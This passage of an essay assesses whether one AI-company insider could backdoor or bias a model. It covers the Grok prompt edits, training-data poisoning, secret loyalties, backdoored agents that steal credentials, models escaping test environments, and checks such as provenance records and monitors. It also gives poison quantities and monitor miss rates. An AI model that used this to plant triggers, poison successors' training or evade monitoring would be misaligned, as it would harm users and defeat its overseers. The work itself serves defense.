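A secretly loyal model might do this work itself by tampering with the training of its successors, but nobody appears to have demonstrated this. The closest result is subliminal learning, in which one model passes traits to another through innocent-looking data. In those experiments, researchers arranged the transfer, and the two models had to start from the same weights.

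The last step, making the change useful, depends mostly on which behavior the insider targets. A password that removes a model's refusals is useful to anyone who knows it and can enter it, but a loyalty is useful only if the model has enough capability and access to the world to act for whoever it is loyal to.

### Two unauthorized edits to Grok

The best-documented cases of one employee changing a commercial chatbot both concern the system prompt of xAI's Grok, and neither involved any training.

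In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt, which xAI let them read, told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Several of them posted the instruction on X. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation." The employee had come from OpenAI and, in Babuschkin's words, had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet." According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help, and that code reviewers had missed it.

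xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. Grok 3 had come out only the week before, so the instruction probably stood for about a week at most. Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that the system was working, since the company keeps its prompts open. The openness did work, but the company's own reviewers had already let the line through.

On May 14, 2025, at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when users asked it about baseball, video games or a photograph from a dog show. A New York Times reporter documented the behavior the same day, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The answers appeared to have stopped spreading by Thursday, May 15. Late that day, xAI said that an employee had violated company policy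 by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

xAI said the employee had got around its existing review process for prompt changes, a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company restored the earlier prompt and promised stricter review.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok before the fix. She told the Associated Press that someone had evidently hard-coded the answer and made a mistake that caused it to come up far more often than intended (AP story in Newsday, 2025). If she is right, the edit failed because of that mistake, and a narrower edit might have lasted longer.

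Outsiders have only xAI's word that one employee acted alone in either case. Both edits suited Musk's public views or interests, and The Decoder asked whether the company was steering Grok on purpose. Babuschkin said Musk had no part in the February change. If xAI's account is true, one person at a frontier developer could change what a product told a very large number of users, without poisoned data or extra computing, and despite a review process. Neither edit lasted, partly because anyone could read one and the other affected answers on every subject.

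Between the two edits, Grok still gave softer answers about Musk and Trump after xAI had removed the February instruction. In tests in April it no longer named them as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected another method of control, such as fine-tuning. When someone called for more openness about such methods, Babuschkin answered "Good point." An ordinary model update could explain the softer answers just as well. Users had no way to tell which explanation was right, though they had been able to settle the February question by reading one line of the prompt.

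### The ByteDance intern

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused a doctoral intern of sabotaging the training of a model. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company claims that he tampered with an internal research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance dismissed him in August and reported him to his university. By November it was suing him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. He has repeatedly denied the accusation, and no ruling appears to be public.

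Posts on Chinese social media claimed that a ByteDance intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 H100 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the claims exaggerated. It said the episode had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The intern worked on the advertising technology team, but Insurance Journal (2024) describes the lawsuit as being about an attack on infrastructure for training a large language model, so it is unclear what kind of model was involved.

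The ByteDance intern had an intern's access to one research project. In its reported statements, ByteDance did not explain how it found out about the tampering. If the tampering began in June, the company dismissed him one to three months later.

Legal experts told Chinese media that the size of the claim fits the company's direct losses, including wasted computing. At the Together AI rental price, 8 million yuan would pay for about 276,000 H100-hours, some 600 times what the example fine-tuning job on a trillion-weight model needs. The claim may also cover other losses, but if computing makes up much of it, an intern allegedly wasted far more computing than most poisoners would use before anyone stopped him.

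However, breaking a training run is much easier than steering one. Almost any change can make a run fail, and colleagues will notice the failure when they look at the results. A poisoner has to teach the model one particular thing while keeping the run looking normal. So the ByteDance case, if the accusation is true, is evidence that a junior employee can interfere with training code, but not that such a person can decide what a model learns.

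### Cases from 2026 and cases nobody has found

The insider cases that made news in 2026 mostly concern information. Washenko (2026) reported on October 1, in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, that OpenAI had fired three employees for allegedly sharing information with an outside AI safety group. Two weeks later, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, described an alleged attempt to make recordings, which researchers saw as a reason for AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. In an older case, a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google engineer found guilty*.

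These cases show that people inside AI companies sometimes abuse their legitimate access, which is the starting point for both theft and tampering. None of the cases involved altering a model. No public report from 2026 or earlier appears to describe an employee who implanted a lasting behavior in a commercial model through its training.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Both Grok edits were conspicuous, and a disrupted training run usually is too, but a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and a company that found one might deal with it privately. If each case had only a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) that five cases had all stayed hidden. That doesn't make hidden cases likely, but a few could easily exist without the public knowing.

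### How many people would have to miss it?

One argument that a single engineer could not do the whole job is that too many people handle a frontier model. Different teams gather the pretraining text, run the later stages, test the model and prepare the product. A major release takes a lot of staff time and computing, so a company is unlikely to adopt one team's model, let alone one engineer's, without wide agreement. If so, an engineer could spoil a private copy but not the model that customers use.

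This is a strong argument against an engineer who wants to put forward an altered copy of the model. It is weaker against poisoned data in a planned training run, because everyone who works on the model afterwards unknowingly passes the poison along. The argument's strength depends on how many people look closely at the altered item, and for one dataset among many that may be nobody.

More reviewers do not help much if the company overrides them. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o although some of its expert testers felt that something was off. In 2026 two OpenAI employees warned executives that security around its models was inadequate. The executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a story by New York Times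 reporters. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. The warning was not about tampering by staff, but a company that ignores such a warning under deadline pressure might also ignore an employee's doubts about a dataset.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly write in their 2025 report for Forethought that even dictators rely on other people, which spreads power through society. They argue that advanced AI will remove that dependence, so that a small group or even one person could stage a coup. They usually have in mind the leader of an AI project, a head of state or a military official.

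In one scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore insert a secret loyalty into its successor if a leader orders it and no law forbids it. That leader can act alone because AI systems have taken over work that human staff might have refused or reported.

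The scenario requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power. The 2025 paper noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought this could plausibly happen within five or ten years. The argument applies much less to a staff engineer, who cannot replace colleagues with obedient AI. An engineer could still ask the company's AI agents for help, but the agents might refuse, and colleagues might read the instructions.

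Davidson's January 2026 note, which he describes as rough, includes an ordinary AI company employee among the possible attackers. The three attacks that concern him most are a loyalty that is always active, a loyalty that a password switches on, and a password that removes all safety guardrails. He believes they become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development, because a compromised model could then corrupt the models it helps to build. He finds the guardrail password much less worrying than the loyalties but thinks it may be much harder to defend against.

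Each password attack also requires someone to plant the behavior during training and later supply the password where the deployed model will read it. An engineer acting alone therefore still needs suitable access when the model is in use. An ordinary customer account might be enough if the password works in the public product, but in the loyalty attack that Davidson describes, the insider introduces the password inside the company.

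The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* doubts that an individual researcher could install a loyalty without significant help from AI, so it is close to the argument from many hands about what one engineer could do today. They differ mainly on how long the company's need for many people will protect it. Davidson expects that, by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, companies will more likely than not be recording all their training data in a tamper-proof way, partly because AI will have sped up the engineering. If they are not, automation would remove the human witnesses without good records to replace them.

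### An answer for each target

One engineer could probably get a fixed response to a fixed trigger into a released model, though the result would be nearly useless to them. In several experiments, the change took at most a few hundred examples. The engineer could add these to a training run that is already planned, and the company's routine tests would be unlikely to include the trigger. Nobody has shown this in a frontier model, and later training might erase the change.

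A trigger that causes a harmful action would be more useful to the engineer, who might manage to plant one alone but could not count on success. The published thresholds vary widely, as do results from runs with different random seeds, and the company trains its main model only once. Safety training also works against a trigger that unlocks forbidden answers, and separate classifiers may block those answers even if the model gives them. The engineer could test the trigger on the released product, but if it had failed, trying again would mean taking the same risk with the next model.

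An engineer who wants to slightly bias a model's ordinary answers has to trade speed against secrecy. One person with access to the system prompt can bias a chatbot overnight, as the two Grok edits suggest, but users noticed both edits within days. Poisoned pretraining data would be less conspicuous, but clean fine-tuning might remove most of the bias, as it did for Graf and colleagues. A late round of fine-tuning is more promising, since 3,000 demonstrations gave a 70-billion-parameter model a mild preference for Russia. An engineer working alone could perhaps use this method to create a lasting bias about an obscure company or person, but seems unlikely to sustain one on a popular subject for long enough to influence many people.

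Whether one engineer could create a secret loyalty alone depends on how much the model has to decide for itself. Lamerton and Roger created narrow loyalties in models of up to 32 billion parameters, so creating one does not take a large team. But they controlled everything that an engineer at a company would not, and their 60,237 conversations would be a lot of text for one person to add to a company's data under their own name. One engineer probably could not take such a loyalty all the way to release, although no single step is known to be impossible.

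One engineer with ordinary access almost certainly cannot yet give a model a broad loyalty. No researcher appears to have published an example, even with full control of the training, so the engineer would have to invent a method before starting the covert work. An executive would also lack a method, but could assign the research to other people or to AI systems and describe it as something else.

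## Which checks would stop one person or force them to involve others?

An engineer can change a model alone only if nobody else has to agree to the change and nobody notices it in time. Some checks would force the engineer to find an accomplice, while others mainly raise the chance of getting caught. The table compares four checks that a company could apply between preparing a dataset and releasing a model.

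| Check | What a lone engineer would then need | What it catches best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | An accomplice, or a reviewer who overlooks the change | Short, readable changes, such as a new reward weight | Poison spread through a large dataset |
| Records of where each example came from | A way to alter the records, or the nerve to add poison under their own name | Data that someone slipped in or altered | Poison that someone added openly |
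| Limits on who can write to the released checkpoint | Help from someone with that access | A swapped or edited model | Poison in a model the company approved |
| Independent rebuilding or testing | A behavior that the testers do not find | A model that differs from its recorded recipe | Poison in the recorded data, and triggers nobody tries |

### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, a system accepts a change only after someone other than its author approves it. Anthropic called this necessary for securing advanced AI in an older policy statement, *Frontier Model Security*, and noted that manufacturing, food and finance companies use similar reviews. It wanted the rule to cover every system for developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. If the rule left one out, an insider could make the change there.

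A large dataset is harder to review than a new reward weight. Reading Lamerton and Roger's 60,237 training conversations at one minute each would take about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. A reviewer would instead look at a description and a few samples, so approval would provide little evidence about the rest.

Employees also must not be able to skip the rule. At xAI, reviewers missed the February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt, and an employee got around the review for another edit in May. More careful reviewers might have stopped the first edit, but stopping the second would have required a system that rejects unreviewed changes. Even then, the system's administrator may be able to turn the rule off, and a manager can press a subordinate to approve a change.

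### Records of where the data came from

A provenance record lists where each training example came from, who added it and when. It can also store a hash of each file, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Before training, the company can recompute the hashes and reject any file that does not match the record. An engineer then cannot quietly add or edit examples unless they can also change the record, so someone else should control it.

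If someone adds poisoned examples through the normal route, the record will accurately name the engineer who added them, and investigators could look up that entry if the model later behaved strangely. But the record does not show whether an example is harmful.

In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson proposes combining three safeguards: preventing anyone from swapping a deployed model or its prompt, auditing the trained model, and keeping a tamper-proof record of all training data. The company could use the record to filter out poison before training, or keep the data to guide audits afterwards. He advises extra caution with data that models generate midway through training, which a company might add only if it can trace and vet it. He thinks an attacker is in a much stronger position without the record, and that a company should rely on the other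 two safeguards alone only temporarily. In January 2026, he suspected that frontier companies were using only the audits.

### Finding a few poisoned examples

A company can also have a model read its training data and report anything suspicious. Lamerton and Roger tested this on the three datasets in which they had mixed the conversations that train the loyalty with ordinary ones. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The second column of the table is calculated from the poison rate, because Lamerton and Roger report only how many of the conversations rated most concerning were poisoned.

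| Poison rate | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Rated 5 out of 5 | Of those, poisoned | Of those, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The monitor gave the top rating to two clean conversations in every sample, a false alarm rate of about 2 percent. Across the three samples, it gave that rating to nine of the roughly 22 poisoned conversations they probably held, so it may have missed more than half. Both estimates are rough because the samples are small. Lamerton and Roger argue that even at the lowest rate, one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, but they caution that some poisoned data may pass this kind of monitoring.

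A simple trigger needs far less poison than any of these datasets contained. If m poisoned examples lie among N in total, and a reviewer draws k at random, the chance that the sample holds at least one is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − k/N)^m

The table shows the chance for 250 poisoned examples. The middle dataset is the same size as the supervised fine-tuning set in the Olmo 3 procedure.

| Sample size | 1 million examples | 2.1 million examples | 10 million examples |
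|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 11% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 70% | 22% |

To have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one poisoned example, the reviewer has to sample about 1.2 percent of the data, whatever its size. That is 25,000 of the 2.1 million examples, and the monitor would still have to recognize the poison. If someone had added all 60,237 conversations used to train the loyalty to that set, a sample of 100 would contain at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. So a behavior that takes a lot of data to install is also easier to find by sampling.

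A company could have the monitor read everything instead. Reading the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples would cost about $2,100, assuming 1,000 tokens per example and $1 per million tokens. At the same price, reading Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens would cost about $5.9 million. False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. At a 2 percent false-alarm rate, the monitor would flag about 42,000 clean fine-tuning examples. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned ones, only about one in 170 flagged examples would be poisoned, and people would have to sort through the rest.

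Records of who contributed each example make poisoned examples much easier to find. Suppose an engineer contributed 5,000 of the examples, including the 250 poisoned ones. A reviewer who draws 100 from that engineer's contribution has a 99 percent chance of picking at least one poisoned example. Taking a small sample from every contributor would therefore protect a company much better than taking one random sample of the whole set.

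### Protecting the released checkpoint

To keep one engineer from replacing the checkpoint (the saved copy of a model's weights) that customers use, a company can limit write access to a few people, require two of them to approve each release, and have its servers refuse any file whose hash does not match the approved one. An engineer with an altered copy would then need help from someone with release rights.

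Developers can check the model's output as well as the file. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on October 19, 2026, the company has built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic also began signing all text that passes between its internal systems, which exposed one rare, harmless error.

None of this helps if the approved model is already poisoned.

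### Rebuilding and testing the model

A second team could retrain the model from the recorded data and settings and compare the result with the original, which would expose a change that nobody recorded. Repeating pretraining would be extremely expensive, close to $1 billion for a run the size of Grok 4's at the rental price used above, but repeating the later stages would cost far less. Training runs vary by chance, so the two sets of weights would not match exactly, and the team would have to judge whether the difference was larger than normal.

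An exact rebuild also reproduces any poison in the recorded data. To find it, the team would have to retrain without some of the data, such as everything one person contributed. Pallakonda and colleagues did something similar with their agents that secretly sent out credentials. They trained a clean version of each agent the same way but without the poisoned half of the data, then measured how far each model's weights had moved from the starting model. The poisoned agent's weights had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean version's at 4 billion parameters and about 1.5 times as far at 8 billion. A few hundred poisoned examples among millions would move the weights much less, perhaps too little to distinguish from chance.

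The researchers found another test that needs only the model itself. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, the agents occasionally sent the credentials even without the trigger. At the highest temperature, the agents did so on 2 to 4 percent of ordinary requests, while the clean twins never did in 12,000 attempts. The researchers recognized the harmful command because they had written it. A tester who did not know what to look for would need a general detector of harmful commands, and nobody has tried the method that way.

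Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned agent with 8 billion parameters scored within 0.3 points of its unpoisoned twin on a truthfulness test, and the poisoned agents did better than their twins on a test of safe refusals. These tests measure average behavior, and the backdoor changed nothing until the date triggered it.

Independent testers would have a similar problem finding a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying each plausible politician under each plausible condition, but they consider a full search too expensive. Testing 2,000 possible principals under ten conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 400,000 conversations. They think methods that examine the model's internal workings may do better, but they did not test those methods.

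### Watching what the model does

The last chance to catch a harmful action is when the model tries to carry it out. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each command an agent issues. A small classifier with 66 million parameters first sorts commands into safe, warning and critical. A language model then reads the conversation around each critical command and judges whether the user's request justifies it. The classifier's training data of 11,671 commands did not include the credential theft.

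| Monitor | Thefts caught | Legitimate commands flagged | Average delay per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The test covered 10,007 commands. The legitimate ones were varied, but every malicious one was the same theft in a different conversation, so the 100 percent detection rate is weak evidence that other harmful commands would be caught. About a third of the commands seem to have been malicious, since the smallest judge caught 99.94 percent of the malicious ones and missed only two. In real use almost all commands would be legitimate, and a false alarm rate of 1.73 percent would produce 17,300 false alarms for every million legitimate commands.

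A monitor like this forces an insider to involve someone else if a different team runs it. An engineer who poisoned the training would also have to disable the monitor, or get someone else to. But the monitor can only catch actions, so it would not notice an assistant that describes one company a little too favorably. Davidson warns that a password that removes a model's safety guardrails could also be used to take over monitoring models. A company could reduce that risk by using a monitor trained on different data.

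### What companies say they do

In 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its most capable models, which it said included two-party authorization, change management (a set procedure for altering systems) and limits on how much data can leave its network. It said the first version "will almost certainly not be perfect." These measures protect weights against theft. Two-party authorization might also stop someone from altering the weights, depending on which actions it covers.

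Anthropic's policy at the time also promised controls against "basic insider risk" but not against sophisticated or state-compromised insiders, according to a passage quoted in the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The May 2025 version counted insiders as sophisticated if they had standing access to systems that process model weights, or the right to request it. That probably included engineers who run fine-tuning jobs. The post argued that Anthropic probably did not meet even the narrower standard, mainly because it had also promised to withstand corporate spies.

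The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July 2026 goes much further in what it recommends. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, it calls for controls that restrict every employee, including the chief executive, and that account for unauthorized changes to models. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

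The same policy says that such AI would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4." RAND, a US research institute, defined five security levels in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. Each level describes the attackers a developer should be able to withstand:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals who attack when they see an opportunity
- SL3: criminal groups and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by leading state cyber units
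- SL5: those units' top-priority operations

RAND's advice includes keeping weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and running a program to detect insider threats. RAND's security levels concern theft, so a company could reach a high level and still accept a poisoned dataset from an employee.

Anthropic's own plans address the problem more directly. By January 1, 2027, it aims to have central records of all critical development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by human and AI insiders. It gives manipulated training as one reason for this. Anthropic also checked whether a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards fit the document that describes how its models should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. The data may have been clean, but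 a sample can easily miss a few hundred poisoned examples, as the sampling table shows.

After the May 2025 incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. In July, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts, US lawmakers were still asking which checks xAI had put in place (U.S. Senate, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

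### What outsiders have confirmed

The table separates these statements by how far anyone outside the company has been able to check them.

| Measure | Status according to the company | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| xAI publishes Grok's prompts | In place since May 2025 | Reporters read them on GitHub |
| xAI employees cannot skip prompt review | Promised | None known |
| xAI monitors Grok around the clock | Promised | None known |
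| Anthropic uses two-party authorization | In place since 2025 | None known |
| Anthropic checks which weights produce its answers | Prototype | None known |
| Anthropic searches central records for insider threats | Goal for January 2027 | Not yet applicable |
| Controls on all insiders, including the chief executive | Recommended to the industry | Not applicable |

Reporters could confirm the first promise because anyone can open the page, and Newsday quoted some of the instructions published there. But the live product could use a different prompt from the published one. Anthropic has removed details from its public roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. That is a fair reason, but the removal leaves outsiders with little to test.

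Outside reviews so far have looked at related questions. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One of the eight dangers in that report is that the AI itself, rather than an employee, poisons future models' training data. Monitoring that catches an AI doing this might also catch an employee, if the company applies it to both. In a later risk report, Anthropic clarified that it had tested the defenses of only one key component of its training monitoring.

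Companies can also overlook a route. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million conversations on its human-feedback platforms without its biological weapons filters, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not considered those platforms a source of risk in its first risk report, in February. The lapse concerned misuse, and nobody has suggested that the contractors poisoned anything. But people rate a model's answers on platforms like these, and Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were other problems it didn't know about.

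Anthropic has promised an external review of its risk reports if a model can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. It also commissions a yearly review of whether it follows its policy, but that review covers procedures, not how well the safeguards work. Employees can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 of them receive the full risk reports, so more people could notice and report a dishonest executive. This would help less against an engineer whose poisoned dataset looks ordinary to everyone who sees it.
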